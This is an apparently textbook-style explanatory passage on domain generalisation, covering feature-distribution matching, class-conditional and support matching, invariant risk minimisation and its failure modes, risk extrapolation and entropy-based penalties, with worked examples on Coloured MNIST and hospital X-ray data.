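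The guarantee is weak when that ideal is not met. Suppose a yes-or-no feature is present in 57% of inputs in half of all domains and 43% in the other half, and L* is zero. With the 0–1 loss, the theorem allows a 70% chance that the unseen error exceeds the average by ten percentage points. Such an excess is impossible, because a seven-point change in the feature's frequency cannot move the error rate by more than seven points.

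Dong and colleagues interpret L* as the level of label noise. L* also includes concept shift, because one function has to serve every domain. It grows when the representation discards useful information, so the theorem supports matching only if matching leaves L* small.

Another condition is that I(Z; D) covers all domains, while training can match features only across the seen ones. Dong and colleagues show that the seen domains are a good substitute if the trained weights depend little on which domains were in the training set. They propose reducing that dependence by also matching gradients across domains.

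They also prove that batches are often too small to determine a domain's feature distribution. If the number of features exceeds the number of examples by more than one, infinitely many domains are consistent with the batch. For example, a covariance matrix for 512 features has 131,328 distinct entries, and a batch of 64 images is far too small to estimate them all. Sun and Saenko did not face this problem, because they applied CORAL to 31 class scores with batches of 128.

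Dong and colleagues match each feature separately, sorting its values in each domain and pairing them in order. This needs far less data, but it misses differences in how features combine. In Coloured MNIST, shape and colour each have the same frequencies in every domain, so if one feature recorded shape and another recorded colour, there would be no difference for this method to correct.

Colour alone also has the same marginal distribution across domains, which may be why matching methods do poorly on this data set. In Dong and colleagues' comparison, averaged over the choice of unseen domain, DANN scored 57.0%, CORAL 58.6% and MMD 63.3%, compared with 57.8% for pooled ERM. These figures are somewhat high because the comparison used data from the unseen domain to select models.

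### A perfect match with opposite labels

Zhao and colleagues constructed an example of a problem that can be solved before matching but not after. The inputs are single numbers, spread evenly between −1 and 0 in one domain and between 1 and 2 in the other. In both domains, the label is 1 if the input lies between −½ and 1½, and 0 otherwise. A classifier that uses this rule makes no errors in either domain.

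Now let the representation add 1 to negative inputs and subtract 1 from positive ones. The features are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both domains, so no discriminator can do better than guessing and every measure of mismatch is zero. But the labels now conflict:

| | First domain | Second domain |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | −1 to 0 | 1 to 2 |
| Inputs with label 1 | Above −½ | Below 1½ |
| Features with label 1, after shifting both domains | Above ½ | Below ½ |
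| Features with label 1, after also reflecting the second domain | Above ½ | Above ½ |

At every feature value, the two domains have opposite labels, so the error rates of any classifier that uses these features add up to 1 across the two domains. A classifier that is perfect in the first domain is wrong on every example in the second. The joint error λ in the bound of Ben-David and colleagues (a different λ from the penalty weight) has therefore risen from 0 to 1.

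In the decomposition by Dong and colleagues, the representation turns all of the covariate shift into concept shift. The inputs determine the domain completely, so if both domains are equally likely, I(X; D) is 1 bit and I(Y; D | X) is 0. For the representation Z, I(Z; D) is 0 and I(Y; D | Z) is 1 bit. L* also rises from 0 to ½, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee.

The last row of the table shows a harmless match. Reflecting the second domain as well as shifting it (z = 2 − x) also matches the features perfectly, and one classifier is then correct in both domains. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* describes the general problem as a lack of identifiability, in which two hypotheses fit the labelled source data and the unlabelled target data equally well but predict different target labels. Choosing between them requires an additional assumption.

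Zhao and colleagues wrote about domain adaptation. If both domains are instead seen in training with labels, the bad match immediately shows up as an average error of 50%. But if the inputs between 1 and 2 belong to an unseen domain, training does not determine whether the representation shifts or reflects them.

### The cost of matching when class frequencies differ

If the classes are more common in one domain than in another, even the best possible match causes errors. Zhao and colleagues prove that, for any classifier on the features,

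R₁ + R₂ ≥ ½ (√JS(Y) − √JS(Z))²

R₁ and R₂ are the error rates in the two domains. JS(Y) is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the domains' label distributions, and JS(Z) is the divergence between their feature distributions. The result applies when JS(Y) is at least as large as JS(Z). In that case, reducing JS(Z) raises the lower bound on the errors.

For the pneumonia rates at NIH and Mount Sinai (1.2% and 34.2%), the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the label distributions, JS(Y), is about 0.163 bits. If the features match perfectly, the divergence between the feature distributions, JS(Z), is zero, and the error rates at the two hospitals must add up to at least 8.2%.

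A simpler argument gives a much stronger limit. If the features have the same distribution at both hospitals, the classifier must report pneumonia equally often at both. Its error rate at each hospital is at least the gap between how often it reports the disease and how often the disease occurs. Pneumonia occurs in 34.2% of cases at one hospital and 1.2% at the other, so the two error rates must add up to at least 33%. A classifier that ignores the image and always answers "no pneumonia" has error rates that add up to 35.4%, so a classifier with perfectly matched features could improve on that total by at most 2.4 percentage points.

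When both hospitals are among the seen domains, the classification loss penalises such a match, and λ sets the trade-off between matching and classification. Zhao and colleagues show that the same limit applies even if each domain has its own representation.

Matching can also fail without label shift. In the example with inputs between −1 and 2, both labels are equally common in both domains, so the lower limit is 0, even though the error rates add up to 1.

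Zhao and colleagues also trained DANN to transfer between three collections of digit images (MNIST, USPS and SVHN). In all four transfers they plotted, target accuracy rose within the first ten iterations and then slowly fell, while source accuracy kept rising. They attribute the fall to differences in how often each digit appears in the collections. The fall is consistent with their theorem, but it could also occur if DANN gradually matched some digits to the wrong ones.

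### Matching class by class

One fix is to match P(Z|Y) instead of P(Z). X-rays with pneumonia would then have the same feature distribution at every hospital, as would X-rays without it, but disease rates could differ between hospitals. Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020) call this condition generalised label shift in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*. When class frequencies differ, a classifier can still be perfect in every domain under this condition, which is impossible if P(Z) is matched.

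If the condition holds, a classifier has the same error rate within each class in both domains, and only the mix of classes changes. Tachet des Combes and colleagues conclude that the two overall error rates total at most twice the highest error rate within any class. For example, a classifier that misses 10% of pneumonia cases and raises a false alarm for 5% of other patients would have an overall error rate of about 5.1% at NIH and 6.7% at Mount Sinai. The total, 11.8%, is below the 20% limit and far below the 33% minimum that matched marginals would impose.

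Matching feature distributions within each class also rules out the bad representation in Zhao and colleagues' example, where label 1 occupies opposite halves of the feature range in the two domains, but allows the reflected representation.

In domain adaptation, the target has no labels, so features can't be matched separately within each class. Tachet des Combes and colleagues instead reweight the source examples to match the target's class frequencies, then match the marginal feature distributions. They estimate the weights from the classifier's confusion matrix on the source (how often it predicts each class for each true class) and how often it predicts each class on the target. With NIH as the source and Mount Sinai as the target, each NIH image with pneumonia would count 28.5 times.

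Passing this indirect check is necessary but not sufficient for the classes to match. In Zhao and colleagues' example, the classes are balanced, so all the weights equal 1 and the bad representation passes. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that passing is sufficient if each class occupies its own region of the feature space and that region is the same in both domains.

In domain generalisation, every seen domain has labels, so a method can compare domains class by class. Shui, Wang and Gagné (2021), in *On the benefits of representation regularization in invariance based domain generalization*, use a class-conditional DANN, whose discriminator receives the label along with the features. They show that if the classes are also equally common in every seen domain, which resampling can arrange, then matching the feature distributions within each class matches both P(Z) and P(Y|Z) across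 those domains.

Using MMD or CORAL within each class takes more data. With the 65 classes of Office-Home, a batch of 64 images contains less than one image per class on average. A single discriminator for all classes can apply what it learns from one class to the others.

Class-conditional matching should in principle detect the colour shortcut in Coloured MNIST, because colour agrees with the label more often in one seen domain than in the other. But the matching penalty for using colour is small. With natural logarithms, colour lowers the loss of a perfect discriminator that is given the label by only 0.01, while adding colour to shape lowers the best possible classification loss by about 0.21. Dropping colour altogether therefore lowers the total loss only if λ, the weight on the matching penalty, exceeds about 20.

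Shui and colleagues set λ to 1 on this data set. Their class-conditional DANN scored 27.1% on the unseen domain with reversed colours, about the same as pooled ERM (26.8%). Matching features within each class was the right aim, but at that weight a model could still achieve a lower training loss by relying on colour.

### Matching supports

A weaker requirement than matching the distributions is that the features have the same support, or set of possible values, in every domain, even if the probabilities of those values differ. In *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift*, Ruan, Dubois and Maddison (2022) ask for a representation that meets this requirement and keeps the label as predictable as possible.

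The idea is that a classifier needs training data wherever the unseen domain has inputs, but the proportions need not match. A feature that records whether an X-ray shows pneumonia takes the values "yes" and "no" at both hospitals. Its supports match even though its frequencies differ, so matching supports is compatible with different disease rates. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* makes the related point that adaptation is impossible without overlap between the domains or some other assumption.

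Equal supports do not prevent concept shift. In Zhao and colleagues' example, the bad representation covers 0 to 1 in both domains, so it meets the equal-support requirement. It fails the requirement that the features also predict the label across both domains at once, but a learner can check this only in domains for which it has labels.

Supports are also hard to use with limited data. A value that occurs once in a million inputs is as much a part of the support as one that occurs in half of them, but a finite sample will probably not contain the rare value. In CS-CMNIST, every combination of shape and colour occurs in every domain, so the supports already match, but pooled ERM still needed many training images to do well on the unseen domain.

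### Over-matching

A representation can match the seen domains perfectly within each class and still work poorly on new inputs. Shui and colleagues call this over-matching. In their example, inputs in one seen domain run from 0 to 2, and those below 1 have label 1 while those above 1 have label 0. Inputs in the other run from 3 to 5, and those below 4 have label 0 while those above 4 have label 1. The representation leaves the first domain unchanged, subtracts 2 from inputs between 3 and 4, and replaces each input x above 4 with 5 − x.

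With evenly spread inputs, the features then match within each class, and a classifier that predicts label 1 for features below 1 makes no errors. But the representation jumps from 2 to 1 at the input 4. Suppose an unseen domain is the second seen domain shifted 0.1 to the left, so its inputs run from 2.9 to 4.9 and its label changes at 3.9. If the representation also subtracts 2 from inputs just below 3, the classifier is wrong on 10% of this domain.

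Over-matching causes only half of those errors, the ones on inputs between 2.9 and 3. The smoother representation 5 − x, applied to the whole second domain, matches the seen domains equally well and avoids these errors. No representation could avoid the remaining errors, on inputs between 3.9 and 4, because those inputs had the other label in the seen domain.

Shui and colleagues prove a bound that includes smoothness. Let B be the error rate averaged over the classes, so that each class counts equally. Then

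B_u ≤ average B in the seen domains + κ + αε

- κ is the largest total variation distance between the features of any two seen domains, within the same class.
- ε limits the distance, within each class, from the unseen inputs to those of the nearest seen domain.
- α measures how strongly the representation can separate two inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Training can reduce κ, by matching feature distributions within each class, and α, but not ε, which depends on the unseen domain. But an ordinary network always gives the same features for the same input, which makes α equal to 1 unless the representation is constant, however smooth it is. Shui and colleagues get a more informative value by adding random noise to the features. Even then, with a single feature, their formula guarantees α is below 1 only if any two inputs' feature values differ by less than about 2.4 standard deviations of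 the noise.

The practical method does not depend on this bound. Shui and colleagues mix inputs from the seen domains in random proportions, measure how fast the features change around each mixture, and penalise rapid change. They added the penalty to several methods and tuned it without data from the unseen domain. These are the gains in average accuracy, in percentage points:

| Method | Coloured MNIST | PACS | Office-Home |
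|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled ERM | 3.6 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| DANN | 4.6 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Class-conditional DANN | 5.5 | 3.0 | 2.8 |

On all three data sets, the smoothness penalty helped most for methods that match feature distributions, as expected if over-matching is a real problem. It also helped pooled ERM, which does no matching, so much of the benefit must come from smoothness itself. On PACS, too strong a penalty lowered accuracy again, as the theory would suggest, because a representation that barely changes with its input cannot separate the classes.

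## Can a model learn features whose relation to the label is stable?

The methods in the previous section compare how features are distributed across domains. Concept alignment instead looks for features Z for which P(Y|Z), or the best classifier, is the same in every seen domain. In Coloured MNIST this can exclude colour, because colour matches the label more often in one seen domain than in the other.

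### Why causes should be stable

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, give a reason to expect stable features. A model that predicts an outcome from its causes will generally keep working when someone intervenes on the inputs or changes the surroundings, while one that relies on other correlates may go badly wrong. To look for causes, they collect data under several conditions and keep every model that predicts equally well in all of them. With high probability, the causal model is among those that remain.

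Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the idea with three equations:

x₁ = noise with variance σ²
y = x₁ + noise with variance σ²
x₂ = y + noise with variance 1

The task is to predict y. Its cause is x₁, and x₂ is one of its effects. In one seen domain σ² is 10, and in the other it is 20. These are the best linear predictions in each:

| Inputs | σ² = 10 | σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ only | 1.00 x₁ | 1.00 x₁ |
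| x₂ only | 0.95 x₂ | 0.98 x₂ |
| Both | 0.09 x₁ + 0.91 x₂ | 0.05 x₁ + 0.95 x₂ |

Only the rule based on the cause is the same in both domains. Pooled ERM uses both inputs and gives x₂ a weight of about 0.94. If x₂ were fixed at one million in an unseen domain, pooled ERM would predict about 940,000 regardless of y.

Several other methods also fail on this example. Min-max ERM amounts to reweighting the seen domains, so its weight on x₂ stays between 0.91 and 0.95. Covariate alignment would discard x₁, because its variance differs between the domains. The method of Peters and colleagues requires the prediction errors to have the same distribution in every domain, but the errors of the causal rule have variance 10 in one domain and 20 in the other.

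The causal argument assumes that the mechanism producing the label stays the same. If two hospitals diagnose pneumonia by different criteria, even the causes of the diagnosis have a different relation to it at each hospital.

It also helps little when the label causes the features. Pneumonia produces the signs on an X-ray, so the image shows effects of the disease but none of its causes. Even if the disease looks the same everywhere, P(Y|X) changes with the disease rate, as in the earlier example of the shadow.

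An effect of the label can still be a stable predictor. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analyse a model in which the label comes first and produces normally distributed features z. The log-odds of the label are then

log(η / (1 − η)) + β · z

where η is the frequency of the positive class and β is a fixed vector of weights. If η is the same in every domain, so is the whole relation, and the data cannot show whether the label causes the features or the reverse. If η changes, the first term changes with it. The direction of causation is therefore a guide to where stability is likely, and it is neither necessary nor sufficient.

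People also disagree about the direction of causation between image and label. Arjovsky and colleagues report Bernhard Schölkopf's view that recognising MNIST digits means predicting a cause from its effect, because the writer's intention produced the pixels. They regard most image classification as predicting an effect from its cause, because a person looks at the pixels and produces the label.

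### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed, doesn't require anyone to know the causal structure. It looks for a representation f and a classifier g that

minimise Σᵢ Rᵢ(g ∘ f), where g is the best possible classifier on f's features in every seen domain i

Learning such features is a two-level problem. To test a single candidate f, a learner has to find the best classifier on f's features in each domain separately, and then check whether one classifier is best in all of them.

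For squared error and cross-entropy, the condition means that the average label at a feature value z is the same in every domain where z occurs. It places no restriction on values that occur in only one domain. A representation that kept each hospital's visual signature would therefore satisfy the condition almost automatically, because features from different hospitals would hardly overlap and one sufficiently flexible classifier could be optimal for every hospital.

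Arjovsky and colleagues restrict g to linear classifiers and replace the condition with a penalty. They first considered penalising the distance between g and each domain's best linear classifier. But as f shrinks a spurious feature towards zero, the best classifier enlarges its weight to compensate, so the distance jumps at the point where the feature disappears. They instead measured how far g is from satisfying the equations that define the best linear classifier. But dividing the features by 10 and multiplying the weights by 10 makes this penalty 100 times smaller without changing any prediction. They prevented this by fixing g at the number 1 and leaving everything else to f.

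The resulting method, IRMv1, trains the whole model h to minimise

Σᵢ [ Rᵢ(h) + λ (slope of Rᵢ(w · h) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ]

The risk is lower when predictions are more accurate. The slope shows whether making all of the model's outputs slightly larger or smaller would reduce the risk in domain i. The penalty is zero only if no such change would reduce the risk in any domain.

Coloured MNIst illustrates the penalty in a simple case where the labels are +1 and −1, the loss is half the squared error, and the model outputs +a or −a according to colour. If colour matches the label with probability c, the slope is a(a − (2c − 1)). The ideal a is 2c − 1, which is 0.8 in one seen domain and 0.6 in the other. The compromise, a = 0.7, is too small in the first and too large in the second, with slopes of −0.07 and +0.07. For shape, the ideal a is 0.5 in both domains, so a shape model can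 have zero penalty.

The penalty on the colour model is small, because its two squared slopes add up to only 0.0098. Its losses in the two seen domains add up to 0.51, compared with 0.75 for the shape model, so λ has to exceed about 24 before the shape model has the lower objective value.

In the original experiment, IRMv1 scored 70.8% on the seen domains and 66.9% on the unseen one, where pooled ERM scored 17.1%. The comparison favoured IRM because, as Kamath, Tangella and colleagues point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Arjovsky and colleagues chose IRM's settings partly by its accuracy on the unseen domain and did no such tuning for pooled ERM. *Conditional entropy minimization principle for learning domain invariant representation features* (2022) reports only 16.5% for IRM on the same task, with settings chosen on held-out data from the seen domains. Such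 data favour models that use colour, so the choice of settings probably explains much of the gap between the two IRM results.

### Penalising unequal risks

Krueger and colleagues compare risks instead of classifiers in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020). *Towards out of distribution generalization for problems in mechanics* (2022) describes their starting point as a variation on min-max ERM. Min-max ERM minimises the worst weighted average of the seen risks, with weights of zero or more. Risk extrapolation also permits negative weights, as long as the weights add up to 1.

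On Coloured MNIST, min-max ERM selects colour over shape because colour has errors of 10% and 20% in the seen domains, while shape has an error of 25% in both. Extrapolation with weights of −1 and 2 selects shape instead, because the worst case for colour becomes 2 × 20% − 10% = 30%, while shape stays at 25%. The 30% extends the trend between the seen domains beyond the worse one, to a domain where colour matches the label 70% of the time.

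Krueger and colleagues found a penalty on the variance of the risks easier to optimise. This version is VREx:

Σᵢ Rᵢ(h) + λ × variance of the Rᵢ(h)

Requiring equal risk across domains is different from requiring the same classifier to be best in every domain. In the example with x₁ and x₂, the causal rule has a mean squared error of 10 in one domain and 20 in the other, because y is noisier in the second. The pooled ERM rule has errors of 0.92 and 0.96. Both terms of the VREx objective are therefore lower for the pooled rule, so VREx favours it over the causal rule whatever the value of λ. IRM's penalty on the causal rule is zero despite the difference in noise, so IRM can still select that rule, at least in this example.

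### How many seen domains does IRM need?

Arjovsky and colleagues prove a guarantee for linear models. Suppose the input has d dimensions and a linear representation of rank r keeps r independent combinations of them. If one classifier using this representation is the best in at least d − r + d/r sufficiently varied seen domains, it is the best in all domains. With d = 100 and r = 10, this requires 100 seen domains. They expected two domains to be enough in many practical problems, as on Coloured MNIST, but could not extend the proof to nonlinear models.

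Rosenfeld and colleagues find the exact number of seen domains required in their own model. Besides the invariant features, the model has d_e environmental features, whose relation to the label differs between domains. If the observed input is a linear function of all these features, the best solution to the IRM problem is the stable predictor if and only if the number of seen domains exceeds d_e. This result excludes some degenerate cases and assumes unlimited data from each domain.

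With too few seen domains, a classifier that uses only environmental features can satisfy IRM's condition. For example, two environmental features might each have noise of variance 1. In seen domain A, the first feature averages +2 for one class and −2 for the other, and the second is pure noise. In seen domain B, the features swap roles. Each feature's relation to the label changes between the domains, so neither satisfies IRM's condition alone. But their sum, divided by √2, averages +1.41 for one class and −1.41 for the other in both domains, with variance 1. A classifier on this scaled sum is right 92% of the time in both domains, and it satisfies IRM's condition exactly because the same weight is ideal in both.

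In an unseen domain where the first feature has the opposite sign and the second is noise, the same classifier is right 8% of the time. Even if the truly invariant features alone gave 84% accuracy, IRM would still select a model that used the sum, because that model has a lower risk in the seen domains. Adding this domain to the training set would solve the problem, since no combination of the two features relates to the label in the same way in all three domains.

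Image benchmarks typically have three seen domains, for which the theorem permits only two environmental features, and photographs surely have far more. The synthetic linear experiments in *Conditional entropy minimization principle for learning domain invariant representation features* also suggest that the number of domains matters. With six domains, IRM averaged 86% accuracy on both data sets, although the results varied widely between runs. With three domains, every method, including IRM and pooled ERM, scored 51% or 52%.

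Kamath and colleagues reach a more optimistic result for inputs with finitely many possible values. If the probabilities in each domain are a sufficiently regular (analytic) function of some underlying parameters, almost any two seen domains are enough for exact IRM to identify the predictors that are invariant everywhere. The results differ because a representation can group a finite set of inputs in only finitely many ways, so it would be a coincidence if an unstable grouping looked stable in both seen domains. With continuous features, a learner can adjust the weights of a combination until it looks stable, as with the sum above.

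### Nonlinear models can look invariant

For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that scores almost perfectly on IRM's penalised objective but is not invariant:

1. In the space of environmental features, draw a ball around the centre of each class in each seen domain, large enough to hold nearly all of the seen examples.
2. Inside the balls, use only the invariant features.
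3. Outside them, use all the features, with the weights that pooled ERM would choose.

The fraction of seen examples outside the balls shrinks exponentially with the number of environmental features. With 512 features and a ball radius about 22% larger than an example's typical distance from its class centre, the theorem bounds the fraction at about one in nine million. The penalty depends on the square of this fraction, so it is close to zero, and no realistic data set could be used to tell this predictor from the stable one.

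Almost every example in a distant domain lies outside the balls. Suppose there are three seen domains, and the unseen class centres are at least 3.2 times an example's typical distance away from all the seen ones. The predictor then gives the same answers as pooled ERM on at least 97% of the unseen examples. If the environmental features also reverse their relation to the label strongly enough, and the seen domains are similar enough for pooled ERM to have relied on those features, more than 94% of the predictor's answers are wrong. Rosenfeld and colleagues say their results extend to the alternatives to IRM, including penalties on the variance of the risks.

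The theorem shows only that such a patchwork predictor exists, and a network trained by gradient descent may well not learn one. Still, the theorem implies that a near-zero IRM penalty in the seen domains is no evidence of how a flexible model will behave far from them.

### What the practical penalty can miss

IRMv1 can also fail on a very simple problem, even with unlimited data. Kamath and colleagues change the probabilities in the two-bit version of Coloured MNIST so that shape matches the label 90% of the time in every domain, while colour matches it 80% and 75% of the time in the seen domains and 10% in the unseen one. The table compares pooled ERM, exact IRM and the solution that IRMv1 approaches as λ grows. Labels are +1 and −1, and the predictions are the model's outputs, signed so that positive values agree with shape.

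| | Pooled ERM | Exact IRM | IRMv1, very large λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction when shape and colour agree | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Prediction when they disagree | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| Loss in seen domain 1 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Loss in seen domain 2 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Loss in the unseen domain | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

Exact IRM ignores colour, but IRMv1 depends on it even more than pooled ERM does, because its penalty only tests whether scaling all the predictions by the same factor would help. In the first seen domain, the best predictions are about 0.95 when shape and colour agree and 0.38 when they disagree. The IRMv1 solution is slightly overconfident when they agree and underconfident when they disagree, and the two errors cancel in the slope of the loss with respect to the scaling factor. They also cancel in the second domain and in every other domain of this family.

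IRMv1 keeps this solution however many seen domains are added, provided colour matches the label more than 72% of the time in each. All three models still choose the label that shape indicates, so each has an error rate of 10% in the unseen domain, and only their confidence differs. With squared error, the problem arises only when shape matches the label more than about 85% of the time, so it does not arise in the original Coloured MNIST, where the figure is 75%.

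The contrast was weaker with real networks and images. Kamath and colleagues found that IRMv1 had a clearly lower loss on unseen domains than pooled ERM with the original data. With the new probabilities, the two did about equally well, although in theory IRMv1 should have done worse. IRMv1's disadvantage became clearer in a network that processed shape and colour separately.

Sampling error is a further difficulty, because a relation is almost never exactly stable in a finite data set. Kamath and colleagues took three seen domains in which IRM finds the shape predictor and changed the probabilities by at most half a percentage point. The only model that then satisfied the strictest form of the scalar penalty was one that always outputs zero. The penalty weight λ therefore has to be large enough to discourage the use of colour but small enough to allow for sampling error, and Kamath and colleagues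 know of no principled way to choose it.

*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) proposes the reverse condition, that the model's average output for a given label should be the same in every domain. On two versions of Coloured MNIST, using the better of two training procedures for each method, this approach had losses of 0.64 and 0.29 on unseen domains, compared with 0.69 and 0.47 for IRMv1. A model that always gives both labels a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69. The reverse condition suits Coloured MNIST because the class frequencies and digit shapes are the same in every domain. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that matching outputs within each class can fail if the mix of digits changes.

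### When does IRM beat pooled ERM?

Ahuja, Wang and colleagues compare how much data the two methods need. Under covariate shift alone, both converge to the same predictor, because P(Y|X) is already stable and there is nothing for IRM to exclude. To come within ν of the lowest possible risk, with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough for pooled ERM to have

(8L² / ν²) log(2|H| / δ)

examples. IRM needs the larger of

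(8L² / ν²) log(4|H| / δ) and (16L′⁴ / ε²) log(2 / δ)

Here |H| is the number of candidate models, ε is the largest penalty that IRM allows, and L and L′ bound the loss and its slope. When |H| is large, the first of IRM's two expressions usually determines how many examples are sufficient. With a million candidates and δ = 5%, that expression is only 4% higher than the one for pooled ERM. Neither number is proven necessary, so either method may need fewer examples.

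IRM has an advantage when some features are effects of the label, or share a hidden cause with it. In the linear and polynomial models that Ahuja, Wang and colleagues study, pooled ERM uses these features however much data it has. IRM comes within √ε of the stable predictor's weights if it has

(16L′⁴ / ε²) log(2|H| / δ)

examples. Halving the distance to the stable predictor means dividing ε by 4, which takes 16 times as much data. IRM also needs enough seen domains. Their number has to grow in proportion to nᵖ for n inputs and a polynomial of degree p, so with 20 inputs and a quadratic relation it is of the order of 400. (Two other researchers found an error in the original proof for the linear case. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues corrected it, and the result still stands.)

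The experiments broadly agree with the theory. On CS-CMNIST, the version of Coloured MNIST with covariate shift only, neither method was consistently better. IRM made fewer errors on the original data and on the confounded variant, though its error rate on the confounded variant was still 45%, only slightly better than guessing.

### Filtering out spuriously invariant features

IRM cannot exclude a spurious feature whose relation to the label looks stable in every seen domain. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues prove that this is a particular problem in linear classification when the invariant features determine the label completely. For example, the classifier described earlier, which adds 1 × shape and 0.8 × colour in the simplified CS-CMNIST, makes no errors in any seen domain. It is therefore the best classifier in each, so IRM does not reject it.

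Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues add an information bottleneck, a penalty on how much information the representation carries. In the pooled seen data, the weighted sum of shape and colour takes four values and has an entropy of about 1.61 bits, while shape alone takes two values and has 1 bit. Both classify every seen image correctly, but shape alone has the smaller penalty, so it is selected. They prove that combining a bottleneck with invariance overcomes key failures of this kind, and that it keeps IRM's advantage when the invariant features only partly determine the label. They also prove that linear classification requires much stronger limits on how the domains may differ than linear regression does, and that no method can generalise without these limits.

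Conditional entropy minimisation (CEM), from *Conditional entropy minimization principle for learning domain invariant representation features*, adds to IRM a penalty on H(Z|Y), the uncertainty that remains about the features once the label is known. The theory assumes that the learned representation is a weighted sum of an invariant feature and a spurious one, on a fixed scale. It also assumes that the two features are independent given the label, and that the invariant feature is less uncertain than the spurious one. The uncertainty of the sum is then at least a weighted average of their separate uncertainties, and it reaches its minimum only when the spurious feature has no weight.

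The penalty is closely related to the bottleneck, because

H(Z|Y) = H(Z) + H(Y|Z) − H(Y)

H(Z) is the bottleneck penalty, and H(Y) is fixed by the data. H(Y|Z) is the uncertainty about the label given the features, which the classification loss already reduces. In theory, therefore, CEM adds little to IRM with a bottleneck beyond a stronger emphasis on predicting the label.

The measured difference was much larger. These are the accuracies on the unseen domain, with ten classes in CS-CMNIST and two in the original:

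| Method | CS-CMNIST | Original Coloured MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled ERM | 60.3% | 17.2% |
| IRM | 61.5% | 16.5% |
| Pooled ERM with a bottleneck | 71.8% | 17.7% |
| IRM with a bottleneck | 71.8% | 18.4% |
| IRM with CEM | 85.7% | 17.5% |

On CS-CMNIST, adding IRM to the bottleneck made no difference to the average, so the improvement from 60.3% to 71.8% came from the bottleneck alone.

CEM's assumptions help to explain why it fails on the original data. In CS-CMNIST, the label determines the digit's class, which leaves no uncertainty about shape at that level. In the original, the random flips leave 0.81 bits of uncertainty about the digit group once the label is known, but only 0.61 bits about the colour in the pooled seen data. Minimising H(Z|Y) therefore favours keeping colour, the less uncertain feature.

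## Does correcting both shifts together work better?

Covariate alignment can match the features of two domains perfectly and still pair inputs that have opposite labels. Even if concept alignment makes P(Y|Z) the same in every domain, the error rate rises when feature values with uncertain labels become more common.

Matching P(Z) as well would prevent such a rise. Several groups have therefore trained representations with penalties for both kinds of difference.

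### The combined objective

Nguyen and colleagues train a representation f and a classifier g to minimise

seen risk + α × covariate penalty + β × concept penalty

The covariate penalty is either the MMD or the CORAL mismatch between the seen domains. The concept penalty is the CEM loss, which adds a penalty on H(Z|Y) to IRM. The two versions are called MMD-CEM and CORAL-CEM.

Each part of the objective corresponds to a term in the simpler version of the bound. The seen risk is itself a term, the covariate penalty stands in for Δ₁ (the difference in feature densities), and the concept penalty stands in for Δ₂ (the mismatch between labelling functions).

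The correspondence is loose, and not only because training can compare only seen domains. The CORAL mismatch can be zero even when the densities differ, so a low value does not guarantee a low Δ₁. The entropy penalty H(Z|Y) has no counterpart in the bound. It does not compare domains, and a learner could compute it from the merged data without domain labels.

### Results on CS-CMNIST

Nguyen and colleagues tested the methods on the ten-class CS-CMNIST and on the original Coloured MNIST. For CS-CMNIST they used a network with three convolutional layers, tried 25 pairs of α and β between 0.1 and 10,000, and repeated the whole experiment five times. For Coloured MNIST they used four convolutional layers, ten pairs and three repeats. In both cases they kept the model with the highest accuracy on held-out data from the seen domains. These are the average accuracies on unseen domains:

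| Method | CS-CMNIST | Original Coloured MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled ERM | 60.3% | 51.2% |
| IRM | 62.5% | 51.4% |
| Pooled ERM with a bottleneck | 71.5% | 51.2% |
| IRM with a bottleneck | 71.9% | 52.1% |
| MMD-IRM | 77.2% | 51.4% |
| CEM | 86.1% | 52.5% |
| CORAL-CEM | 89.9% | 52.5% |
| MMD-CEM | 90.7% | 52.0% |

On CS-CMNIST, MMD-CEM beats pooled ERM by 30.4 percentage points. CEM alone accounts for 25.8 of those points, and adding MMD contributes the other 4.6, which removes about a third of CEM's remaining errors. The gain from MMD is real, since the standard deviations across repeats are below one point. The gap between MMD-CEM and CORAL-CEM is too small to show which is better.

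The entropy penalty improved accuracy more than either form of alignment. Adding it to IRM raised accuracy by 23.6 points, whereas adding IRM to pooled ERM raised it by only 2.2. Adding MMD to IRM raised it by 14.7 points, so MMD and the entropy penalty seem to remove many of the same errors. The results support the bound only weakly, because the bound does not include the entropy penalty, which was the most effective.

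The comparison also leaves out MMD and CORAL without a concept penalty, so we can't tell how much of the success required correcting both shifts. Covariate alignment could in principle solve CS-CMNIST by itself. The shape of the digit determines the label and has the same distribution in every domain, so a network that used only shape would have neither classification loss nor mismatch between domains. A network whose features mixed shape with colour would have a mismatch, because colour matches shape more often in one seen domain than in the other.

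### What the 52% on Coloured MNIST hides

The scores on the original Coloured MNIST are all close to 50%, probably because each one averages two fairly good results and one very bad one, rather than because the methods are guessing between the two classes. Nguyen and colleagues follow the procedure of DomainBed, a public test suite that treats each domain in turn as the unseen one, and report a single average per method.

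We can work out what pooled ERM should score under this procedure if it learns the best rule for the merged seen data:

| Colour matches the label in the unseen domain | Colour matches the label in the merged seen data | Feature the best rule follows | Accuracy on the unseen domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45% | Shape | 75% |
| 80% | 50% | Shape | 75% |
| 10% | 85% | Colour | 10% |

The average is 53.3%, slightly above all eight reported scores. Any method can learn shape when the reversed domain is among the training domains, because colour is then no longer useful. When the reversed domain is held out, the network relies on colour and gets nearly everything wrong. A method that had solved the problem would score about 75% whichever of the three domains was held out.

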